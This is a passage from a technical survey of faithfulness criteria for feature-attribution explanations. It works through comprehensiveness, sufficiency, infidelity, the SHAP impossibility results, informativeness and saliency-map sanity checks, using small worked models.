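| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, do hardly better than random scores. The gradient does better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, so which explanation counts as more faithful depends on the measure. DeYoung and colleagues do not favour either measure, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

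In the small model, we can stand in for deletion by setting features to zero, which has the same effect as averaging over random replacements. As contributions, the SHAP scores (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0) and the occlusion scores (2, −1, −1, 0) rank the features identically, with x1 first, x4 second, and x2 and x3 tied for last. The two attributions therefore tie on both measures for any k, although one gives x2 twice the score that the other does. Here is how different rationales do:

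| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | −1 |
| x1, x4 | 2 | −1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | −1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 1 |

If we rank by signed score, the top two features are x1 and x4. If we rank by absolute score, x2 or x3 replaces x4, and comprehensiveness falls from 2 to 1. The rationale with x4, which the model doesn't use, therefore does better than the one with x2, because both measures give better scores to features that raise the output, and the product x2·x3 lowers it. The rationale x1, x2, x3 contains exactly the features that the model uses, yet it does worse than x1 alone on both measures.

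The measures do detect cruder errors. The attribution (0, −0.5, −0.5, 2) swaps the scores of x1 and x4, so it ranks x4 first. The last row of the table shows its results.

### Signs and slopes

Both infidelity and the rationale measures depend on a choice of altered inputs. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) avoids most of that choice by looking at very small changes. It considers classifiers with continuous features and separates the sign of a score from its size.

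An attribution is *locally qualitatively faithful* if every input has a neighbourhood in which the nonzero scores have the right signs. If a feature's score is positive, raising that feature alone must raise the output and lowering it must lower the output. If the score is negative, the effects must be reversed. The attribution is *globally* qualitatively faithful if this holds over the whole range of each feature. A *strongly* faithful attribution must also give a score of zero only where the feature has no effect. Without this condition, an attribution that gives every feature zero would pass, because the sign conditions apply only to nonzero scores.

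Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is locally qualitatively faithful for every differentiable classifier. They also prove that no other locally faithful attribution can contradict its signs. If a score is positive and faithful, then for any small enough change h in that feature,

$$\frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + h, \dots, x_n) - f(x)}{h} > 0$$

As h shrinks, this ratio approaches the slope, so the slope can't be negative, but it can be zero. For example, f(x) = x³ rises everywhere, so a positive score at x = 0 is faithful even though the slope there is zero. Potyka and colleagues describe every qualitatively faithful method as "qualitatively equivalent" to the gradient, which is slightly more than they prove.

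Sometimes no single score can describe a feature's effect. Their example is an anomaly detector that raises the alarm when a measurement x is far from zero in either direction:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^2}}$$

At x = −0.5, the output is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, so the score should be negative. Raising x further to 1 increases the output to 0.73, so the score should be positive. A score of zero would wrongly mean that x has no effect. A negative score is right only near −0.5, and the neighbourhood where a sign is right shrinks as x approaches zero. At x = 0, the output rises whether x increases or decreases, so even a local score cannot be strongly faithful. The same problem arises with health risks that increase when someone's weight is too low or too high.

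For size, Potyka and colleagues require that the scores predict small changes with an error that vanishes faster than the changes themselves:

$$f(x + h) = f(x) + \sum_i h_i\,\phi_i + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|} \to 0 \ \text{ as } \ h \to 0$$

They call this local quantitative faithfulness and prove that only the gradient satisfies it. The result is close to a restatement of the condition, which is the textbook definition of a derivative with φ in place of the gradient.

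If we let the features of the small model vary continuously, the gradient's error is exactly h2·h3. Changing x2 and x3 by 0.1 each gives an error of 0.01, but flipping both gives an error of size 4. We therefore can't infer much about large changes from local faithfulness. The gradient's score of zero on the flat part of the saturated function passes even the strong local test.

Potyka and colleagues also tested several methods on logistic regression, where the weights show the true direction and order of the features' effects. They measured the rank correlation between the weights and each method's scores, averaged over the test data:

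| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

They conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading for continuous data. But the gradient could not have done worse than SHAP in their comparison, because in logistic regression it equals the weights times a common positive factor. SHAP scores in a linear model also depend on how far each feature is from its average, so a feature with a large weight should get a small score when its value is close to average. This probably explains why, for one banknote in their data, two features with weights of −10.2 and −7.5 have SHAP scores of −0.443 and −0.014.

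The test shows that people shouldn't read SHAP scores as slopes. Someone who lowered x3 because its score in the small model was negative would be moving it the wrong way.

### What a criterion consists of

Shanklin and colleagues show that many of these criteria have the same structure. Each consists of three choices:

$$\text{Faith}(\phi) = \mathcal{A}_{x' \sim \nu}\big[\ell(x')\big]$$

The first choice is ν, the distribution of altered inputs x′ to compare with x. The second is an assessment rule ℓ, which turns the outputs at x and x′ into a judgement of the explanation. The third is an aggregation rule 𝒜, which combines the judgements into one number. They express eight published criteria in this form, including the following:

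| Criterion | Altered inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x with random perturbations | Minus the squared gap between predicted and observed drop | Mean |
| Correlation | x with random sets of features at the baseline | The observed drop, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the top features | The drop in output | None needed |
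| Sufficiency | x with only the top features | Minus the drop in output | None needed |

The minus signs make higher values better in every row. The rows differ in how they use an explanation's scores. Infidelity and correlation test every explanation on the same altered inputs and use its scores only in the assessment. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores to choose which input to test, then apply the same assessment rule to every explanation.

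Shanklin and colleagues then construct a model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree. It has four features that are 0 or 1, and switching a feature on never lowers its output. At the input 1111 the output is 20. The other outputs we need are:

| Features removed | Input | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 1011 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 1101 | 18 | 2 |
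| 4 | 1110 | 19 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0011 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 and 4 | 1100 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 1001 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | 0110 | 7 | 13 |

Two explanations, A = (12, 3, 2, 1) and B = (2, 4, 3, 1), can be compared by infidelity, using a perturbation that removes one of the four features at random. The scores in A equal the drops in the model's output when each feature is removed alone, so its infidelity is 0. The scores in B are off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. A is therefore far more faithful by this criterion.

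For sufficiency, we keep only the top two features. A's top two are features 1 and 2, which leave an output of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. B's are features 2 and 3, which leave an output of 7, so its sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Lower is better, so B does better, even though it gives feature 1 a score of only 2 and removing that feature lowers the output by 12.

B also does better on comprehensiveness, 15 to 14. A third explanation, C = (2, 1, 4, 3), ranks features 3 and 4 highest. It does better than B on comprehensiveness, 19 to 15, but worse on sufficiency, 14 to 13. So any two of the criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

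The comprehensiveness of a set of features equals the sufficiency of the remaining features, because removing the set is the same as keeping only the rest. For example, features 3 and 4 have a comprehensiveness of 19 because features 1 and 2 have a sufficiency of 19. High comprehensiveness therefore shows that the remaining features are not enough by themselves, but it does not show that the chosen features are enough.

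### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, calls the two conditions in its definition of faithfulness agreement and validity. For the chosen interventions, agreement requires that

$$\big|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}\big| \le \xi$$

where ξ is the tolerance. In the paper's fuller definition of an interpretable model, the prediction has to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. Validity means that the model's training covered the altered inputs.

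Agreement fits the three-part scheme of Shanklin and colleagues. The interventions supply the altered inputs, the assessment is the size of the gap, and the aggregation takes the worst case, if we read the definition as applying to every intervention in the family. Validity adds a requirement, because the scheme does not exclude altered inputs that the model has never learned to handle. Such inputs can distort removal tests in practice.

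The paper applies the two conditions to existing methods. Gradients violate agreement, since a slope need not match the effect of a large change. Occlusion and SHAP usually violate validity, because their replacement values, such as zero vectors or random words, often produce inputs unlike the training data. The paper proposes training the model on inputs with gaps. Its own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word produces the kind of input it was trained on.

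Steerling-8B's score for each input word is the measured effect of masking that word, so the scores automatically match the effects of masking single words. Validity does not guarantee that they also predict the effect of masking several words together, which is a harder test.

We can see the difference in the small model. Flips are valid interventions there, since all 16 combinations of feature values occur in the data. This is the smallest tolerance at which each attribution passes:

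| Interventions | Gradient | SHAP, per unit | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip any one feature | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip any set of features | 4 | 2 | 4/3 |

No set of four scores can bring the error ξ below 4/3. Flipping x2 or x3 alone raises the output by 2, and flipping both leaves it unchanged. To stay within ξ on the single flips, the scores must predict a rise of at least 2 − ξ for each, and so at least 4 − 2ξ for both together. Since the actual change for both is zero, 4 − 2ξ can't exceed ξ, so ξ is at least 4/3.

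Only one attribution reaches this limit. It predicts a drop of 4 from flipping x1, a rise of 2/3 from flipping x2 or x3, and no change from flipping x4, which the model does not use. The attribution with the lowest infidelity under random flips predicted a rise of 0.4 from flipping x4. Both criteria measure the same gap on the same altered inputs, so x4 gets credit only because infidelity averages the squared gaps instead of taking the largest one.

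### One relation or several

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) examined metrics for explanations of image classifiers and concluded that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. On that view, "faithfulness" refers to several properties. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the word always means the accuracy of an explanation's claim about the model, but does not specify what that claim is.

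Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why criteria for faithfulness disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, specify a shared idea differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. The researchers favour the second reason. All eight of their criteria evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs at x and at altered inputs, which suggests a shared idea. Measurement error can't explain the disagreement in the four-feature model, because every number there is exact.

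The argument against rival ideas is weaker, because the shared standard results partly from how they chose the criteria. Their scheme admits only criteria that compare the outputs of a fixed model. They acknowledge that this excludes tests that retrain the model. It also excludes the view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation, although they mention that view as an example of a rival idea. Their conclusion is therefore well supported for tests of input-output behaviour, but not for faithfulness in general.

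Measurement error can also affect saliency metrics in practice, even with the right specification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* found that the metrics can have high variance, depend on implementation details, and be unreliable for individual images.

The two views have different consequences for anyone trying to rank the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks explanation u above explanation v, given that u is more faithful:

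$$D = P(u \succ_{\text{metric}} v \mid u \succ v)$$

This requires a true order of faithfulness that exists before we choose a metric. Such an order is plausible when v is random, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the study as comparing faithful explanations with random ones. A and B in the four-feature model have no such order until someone specifies what the scores are meant to measure. A correctly gives the effect of removing one feature, while B is better for picking two features that preserve the output.

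Shanklin and colleagues give the more useful account here because they explain how to choose between criteria that measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, which is sensible if nobody knows how people will use the explanation. But if an engineer plans to change one feature at a time, infidelity for single changes is the relevant test, and a poor sufficiency score is no reason to reject the explanation.

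## What one attribution lets a user infer about the model

People use the attribution for one input to guess how the model behaves on others. An applicant who sees a high score for income expects a raise to help their application, and an engineer who sees a low score for a watermark expects the same output without it. The attribution can be correct for the original input without supporting either guess.

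### Two models with the same score

One feature is enough to show the problem. Let x range evenly between −2 and 2, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 2x − x³. Both models average zero over the data and return 1 at x = 1. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output, so x scores 1 in both. But near x = 1 the two models move in opposite directions:

| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | SHAP at 1 | Slope at 1 |
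|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) = 2x − x³ | 1.07 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives x a score of 1 in both models. Converting the scores to units of change doesn't help distinguish the models, because x is the same distance from its average in both.

We can create the same problem in the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 by replacing 2·x1 with 4·x1 − 2·x1³. The output stays the same at all 16 combinations of +1 and −1, and so does every SHAP value, but the slope along x1 at x1 = 1 changes from 2 to −2. The outputs can reveal the change only if x1 takes a value other than +1 or −1.

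### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a general result, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. A user asks a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near x, such as whether raising a feature raises the output, and answers it from the scores alone. The theorem has four premises:

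1. The attribution method is complete.
2. The method is linear, so in a sum of single-feature terms each feature gets the score of its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
3. The model class is moderately rich, so that it contains models that behave alike near x and differently further away, and the reverse. Neural networks easily meet this premise.
4. The baseline or background reaches outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

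Suppose the right answer is yes for one model and no for another. The question concerns only the neighbourhood of x, so we can change either model elsewhere without changing its answer. We change one of them until the output at x minus the average output is the same for both. With several features, linearity lets us give each feature its own term and adjust the terms one at a time. By completeness, the two models must then have identical scores.

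The user sees the same numbers in both cases and has to treat them alike. Suppose the user answers yes to those numbers with probability p. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes, in the worst case over all models for which yes is right, so it is at most p. Specificity is the worst-case chance of a correct no, so it is at most 1 − p. Therefore

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

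A coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. In the worst case, no method of interpreting the attribution scores does better than this coin.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If we move the baseline for integrated gradients from 0 to 0.9, close to the input, x scores 0.1 in the first model and −0.07 in the second, and both signs are correct. With a nearby baseline, models that behave differently around the input are less likely to give x the same score.

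Simple models can satisfy the third premise of the impossibility theorem. For example, a function with three straight pieces can be used in place of 2x − x³. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) overstates what the premise requires when it describes the theorem as a limit on complex models with many linear pieces and contrasts it with the paper's own proof that feature scores cannot represent certain extremely simple functions.

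The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed on a question where every complete and linear method fails. In the one-feature pair, the slopes of 1 and −1 at x = 1 show how each output responds to small changes in x. They are less useful for larger changes. For example, lowering x from 1 to 0 lowers the output of 2x − x³, even though its slope at 1 is negative.

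### Ordinary functions and trained networks

The models in such a proof exist to defeat the user, so it is fair to ask what happens with models that nobody designed for the purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form a·xⁿ − x and prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong local direction at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof gives 0.2858, with the average output over the baseline taken as zero.)

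The problem remains even when the SHAP score is divided by x minus its average, to give a score per unit of change. This is a fairer test because a raw SHAP score is not a slope. For f(x) = x, the raw score is negative whenever x is below its average, even though raising x always raises the output. For f(x) = x³ − x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the score per unit is x² − 1. This is negative throughout, which implies that raising x lowers the output. But the true slope is 3x² − 1, which is positive once x is more than 0.58 away from zero, so the prediction is wrong for 42% of inputs.

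Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the usual way on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, used 20 test examples, and set two tasks. In the recourse task, a user must infer from the scores which way to change a feature to get a better output. In the spurious-feature task, the user must infer whether the output responds to a feature at all.

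Each method's ROC curve plots the rate of correct yes answers against the rate of false ones as the score required for a yes varies. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often ran close to it.

These results matter because no adversary built the networks, but they are hard to weigh because the paper gives only the curves, not the areas under them, which would have shown how far each method beat chance. Thresholding a raw SHAP score also has the same problem as with f(x) = x, so some of the failure on recourse may come from reading contributions as slopes. That would not explain a failure to spot spurious features, where direction doesn't matter.

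### What counts as informative

The impossibility theorem concerns whether the scores can answer a specific question. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026; current version 30 November), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation narrows down the model's behaviour at all.

The user starts with some background knowledge, which they represent as a class 𝓕 of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees. The prediction at the explained input x* rules out some of them, and the explanation φ may rule out more:

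$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{pred}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x^*) = f(x^*)\} \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{expl}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{pred}} : \phi(g, x^*) = \phi(f, x^*)\}$$

Now draw a random sample S of n inputs and list every set of outputs that the remaining models could produce on it. The explanation is informative for that n if, with positive probability, the list gets shorter once we know the explanation:

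$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{expl}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{pred}}|_S\big) > 0$$

If the explanation never shortens the list of possible output patterns, however large the sample, it is uninformative.

An explanation that only repeats the prediction fails this test. For the small model at x = (1, 1, −1, 1), it would be the number 1. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation perfectly faithful because it is exactly what the model computed, but it rules out no more than the prediction already did.

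An attribution can exclude a few models without narrowing the possible outputs at the sampled inputs. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A reported gradient of zero at x* excludes the trees that have a split exactly there. But we can move the split in any such tree slightly without changing its output at any sampled input, so the same outputs remain possible.

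An explanation can also fail because the user already knows what it shows. For example, someone who knows that the model is linear with a slope of 1 along every feature learns nothing from its gradient.

### Which restrictions on the model help

Whether gradients and SHAP are informative depends on how freely the model can vary. Günther and colleagues prove the following, assuming that the data have a positive density over the input space:

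| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; functions with bounded gradients; polynomials of any degree | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of single-feature trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

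#### Gradients

The negative results for gradients rely on a local change to the model. Any model that makes the right prediction at x* can be given the reported gradient there by changing it only inside a ball around x* that is small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs. The changed model fits the explanation, and its outputs on the sample stay the same.

Limiting how steep the model can be does not prevent this, because a slope can go from 1 to −1 over as short a distance as we like. Even a linear function becomes a problem if it may carry tiny wiggles, too small to affect its overall shape. What helps is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If it changes by at most β per unit of x, then

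$$\big|f(x+h) - f(x) - f'(x)\,h\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,h^2$$

The sign of the slope then correctly indicates whether the output rises or falls for any step shorter than 2|f′(x)|/β. For 2x − x³, the slope at x = 1 is −1, and between 0 and 1 it changes by at most 6 per unit, so β = 6. A user who knows both values can infer that lowering x from 1 by up to 1/3 raises the output. The output actually stays above its starting value of 1 until x has fallen by about 0.38. The user can therefore draw conclusions about nearby inputs that have no attributions of their own, but only with both the gradient and β.

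Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The limit doesn't have to hold for the whole model, but someone still has to establish both numbers, because the gradient at a single point does not provide them.

#### SHAP

With continuous features, a deep tree's interventional SHAP scores at x* don't let a user infer its outputs on a random sample, even though SHAP uses outputs from all over the input space. SHAP evaluates the model at inputs that mix values from x* with values from the background, so the scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one value with x*. A random sample of continuous features contains no such inputs. The tree can therefore put each sampled input in a tiny box of its own and return any output there, then adjust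 its output in some other region to restore the average and keep the SHAP scores the same.

That argument needs continuous features, and the small model has none. Of the 15 inputs other than x = (1, 1, −1, 1), 14 share a value with it. If the user's background knowledge is only that there are 16 possible inputs, SHAP is informative in the formal sense, because the scores fix the average output, and a sample that contains all 16 inputs has to respect it. But this excludes very little. Here is another model with the same average output of zero and the same SHAP scores at x, (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0):

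| Input | Small model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 21 |
| (−1, 1, 1, −1) | −1 | −9 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1 | −9 |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −3 | −11 |
| the other ten | same | same |

In the other model, flipping x1 alone has no effect on the output at x, although x1 has by far the largest score. The other model also uses x4, which scores zero. We could have chosen any outputs at 11 of the 15 other inputs, including every input that differs from x in one or two features, and then restored the scores by adjusting the outputs at the four inputs that differ from x in exactly three. So without knowing more about the model, the scores at x place no limits on the effect of flipping any one feature.

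Correlation between features makes attributions even less informative. Günther and colleagues show that if all the data lie on the diagonal x1 = x2, as when one feature copies another, interventional SHAP can be uninformative even for functions that are constant on the cells of a grid. The function's outputs where no data occur can be chosen to produce whatever scores are needed, as in the ring example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

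The result for sums of single-feature trees is the most surprising, because SHAP is at its best on such models. If f(x) is a sum of terms f_j(x_j), SHAP's score for feature j is exactly f_j(x_j) minus its average. SHAP also did well when Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared attributions with the known terms of additive models trained on four real datasets. They measured error by cosine distance, which is zero when two sets of contributions point in the same direction. SHAP's error was between 0.000 and 0.049, and LIME's was between 0.062 and 0.949.

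When a model had a term in several features, they compared that term with the sum of those features' scores. On 2,000 synthetic models, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Exact interventional SHAP should pass this test perfectly because completeness holds for each additive part separately, so SHAP's errors probably came from estimating the values.

Even when SHAP gives each term's contribution exactly, the user can't rule out any pattern of predictions at other inputs. The score measures how far f_j is above its average at one value of x_j. If f_j can be a tree of any depth, it may take any value at the next x_j.

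#### What a depth limit buys

A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. Some samples occupy every leaf, and their outputs then determine the rest of the tree, including its average output over the data. By completeness, the SHAP scores give that average, so a user can rule out any tree with a different average.

This proof uses only the sum of the scores, so it would also work for a rule that divides the total equally among the features. Suppose a user knows that the model has the form c + a·x1 + x2·x3, but doesn't know c or a. The prediction at x = (1, 1, −1, 1) is 1, so c + a = 2. Equal division gives each feature 0.25, from which the user can infer that the average output is zero. So c is 0, a is 2, and the user knows the whole model, even though the scores give the unused x4 as much credit as x1.

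Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and as stronger than the usual idea of faithfulness. It is stronger if faithfulness only means that the explanation depends on the model in some way. But the equal split is informative here and still violates the null condition, so neither property guarantees the other.

The depth limit also restricts behaviour only on large samples. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and the proof requires a sample with points in all of them. The limit therefore guarantees nothing about how the model's output would change if an applicant changed one field.

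SHAP's other faults can remain even when the model is smooth. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives examples of regression models that have unsatisfactory SHAP scores even though their outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and shows that infinitely differentiable models can have the same problem. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x − x³ illustrate a similar point, since both are low-degree polynomials.

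Some other types of explanation are informative however complex the model is, because they describe a region instead of a point. A counterfactual explanation gives an input that the model labels differently from the original. If it is certain to be the nearest such input, every closer input must share the original label, whether the model is a deep tree or a differentiable function. The search methods people use in practice do not guarantee finding the nearest one.

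### The models that training tends to produce

Both theories consider every model in a class, including unusual ones. Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case values, and an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A practitioner can object that training does not specifically select models for which SHAP is misleading. If training rarely produces models like 2x − x³, an attribution might be a good guide most of the time.

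The objection is logically right, because the theorem can be true of a class of models while the scores are useful to someone who draws models from it. Suppose that 90% of trained models have the form c ± x and the other 10% have the form c ± g(x), where g(x) = 2x − x³, both signs are equally likely, and c is an unknown constant that varies widely. The prediction alone then gives almost no information about whether the output rises at x = 1. The SHAP value is 1 or −1, and a user who reads 1 as "rising" and −1 as "falling" is right 90% of the time, although this rule fails on every model in the rare group.

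But the 90% depends on knowing that the rare group is rare. The score is the same for c + x and c + g(x), so a user who has no idea how often training produces functions like g cannot tell how much to trust the score.

The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues address the objection directly, since their ROC curves measure how a method performs across networks that training actually produced. On their datasets, the typical network was apparently not well-behaved enough for SHAP and integrated gradients to do much better than chance. This is evidence against the practitioner's hope, but it covers two tasks, few examples and only neural networks. Günther and colleagues ran no comparable experiment, but they plot the decision boundary of a random forest, a model made of many trees, in which the label changes again a very short distance from the counterfactual. The plot shows that ordinary training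 can produce such a model, but not how often.

The negative results for gradients and SHAP still hold when users rely on several explanations instead of one, as Günther and colleagues show by extending their framework to any finite number of them. A thousand SHAP explanations of deep trees, for example, exclude no more patterns of predictions than one does. A sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the explanation for each input by changing its behaviour on an arbitrarily small part of the input space, which leaves its outputs on the sample unconstrained.

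This extension still requires certainty, so it does not answer the practitioner. Günther and colleagues leave open what many explanations can show with high probability, and the prospects there are better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' guarantee for dropping features on shuffled data also covers deep trees, and a large enough sample of shuffled rows can show with high probability that a feature meets the guarantee's condition. A feature could still have a large effect in a region that the sample missed, but that region would have to be small. The user learns only about average error, not about the output at a particular input.

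For a particular input, the user needs either a known limit on the model, such as β for the gradient, or the model's output at that input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly to get the output.

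## Checks that change the model

We usually have no correct scores to compare a trained network's attributions with, but we can change the model and see whether the scores change as they should. The oldest such checks scramble a trained network. Later ones use models built so that we know what they depend on, or compare several models that predict about equally well.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

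*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two checks for saliency maps, which are image attributions drawn as heatmaps. The paper shows that some of these maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

The weight check computes a map for an image, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. The cascading version randomizes the layers in order from output to input, until nothing the network learned is left. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

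The label check trains a new network on the training images with shuffled labels until it predicts more than 95% of those labels correctly. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The check then compares this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

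- the rank correlation of the signed scores
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the edges in each map

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight check on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. It didn't change guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, didn't change either.

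For integrated gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. This happens because the method multiplies an average slope by the input minus the baseline, and the input has not changed. With a zero baseline, the blank background of a handwritten digit scores zero regardless of the weights, so the shape of the digit always remains. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, and integrated gradients then became sensitive to randomized weights.

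### The task can decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps for a trained network and a random one can be similar for reasons unrelated to the method. For example, if a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does, and a faithful map would highlight the digit for both. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images we test it on.

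They discuss only the weight check, but the label check has the same problem. A network that memorizes shuffled labels still has to use the strokes of the digits, because the rest of the image is blank.

To solve this, they designed tasks in which a trained network must ignore something that a random network responds to. In the two-object task, each input is a pair of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph comes from a group of five classes and the other from a different group of five. The correct label is always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the network has to learn to ignore the other. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% test accuracy.

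In the examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the same classifier before fine-tuning. It also passed when a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and when one network had to classify the digit in an image while another had to classify a shape beside it.

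Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The plain gradient passed the same tasks, so the check gives no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the check may be too weak to separate methods at all.

### Why less similarity isn't always better

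In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe two tests that disagree about guided backpropagation. It did badly on the test that randomizes the model's weights, but it beat the gradient and integrated gradients at finding the image regions whose blurring most affected the output. They attribute the disagreement to two faults in the weight-randomization test.

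One fault is in the similarity measure. For a patch at the same position in maps A and B,

$$\text{SSIM} = m\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

where Cov and Var are the covariance and variances of the scores in the patch, m compares their averages, and c is a constant. If both maps are fresh random noise, the covariance is about zero, which makes the fraction small. A method that returns noise therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which gives them an unearned advantage.

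The other fault is expecting a faithful map to change completely. Suppose we randomize only the upper layers. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the unchanged lower layers and g is the randomized upper layers. If φ does not depend on a feature, neither does the whole network, whatever g is, so the null condition requires that feature's score to be zero before and after randomization. Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, the probability that random weights give the weaker group the larger total contribution is at most about 3%.

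Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. An attribution map that changed completely would have misrepresented that network. They conclude that the weight check can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

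Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check so that it could rank methods. One repair averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. The other drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

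Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. Pure noise no longer gets the best score, because its entropy is about the same before and after the network is randomized, so q is roughly zero.

The complexity measure ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the original order. It usually ranked random maps lower than the old check did, though in some settings random maps still beat Grad-CAM. Hedström and colleagues also rated each check's reliability from 0 to 1, using small and large disturbances to the inputs and the weights. Averaged over their 16 settings, the original check scored 0.61, the smoothed one 0.62 and the complexity measure 0.65, so the repairs helped only a little. Every method they tested passed the simple yes-or-no version.

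### What a pass shows

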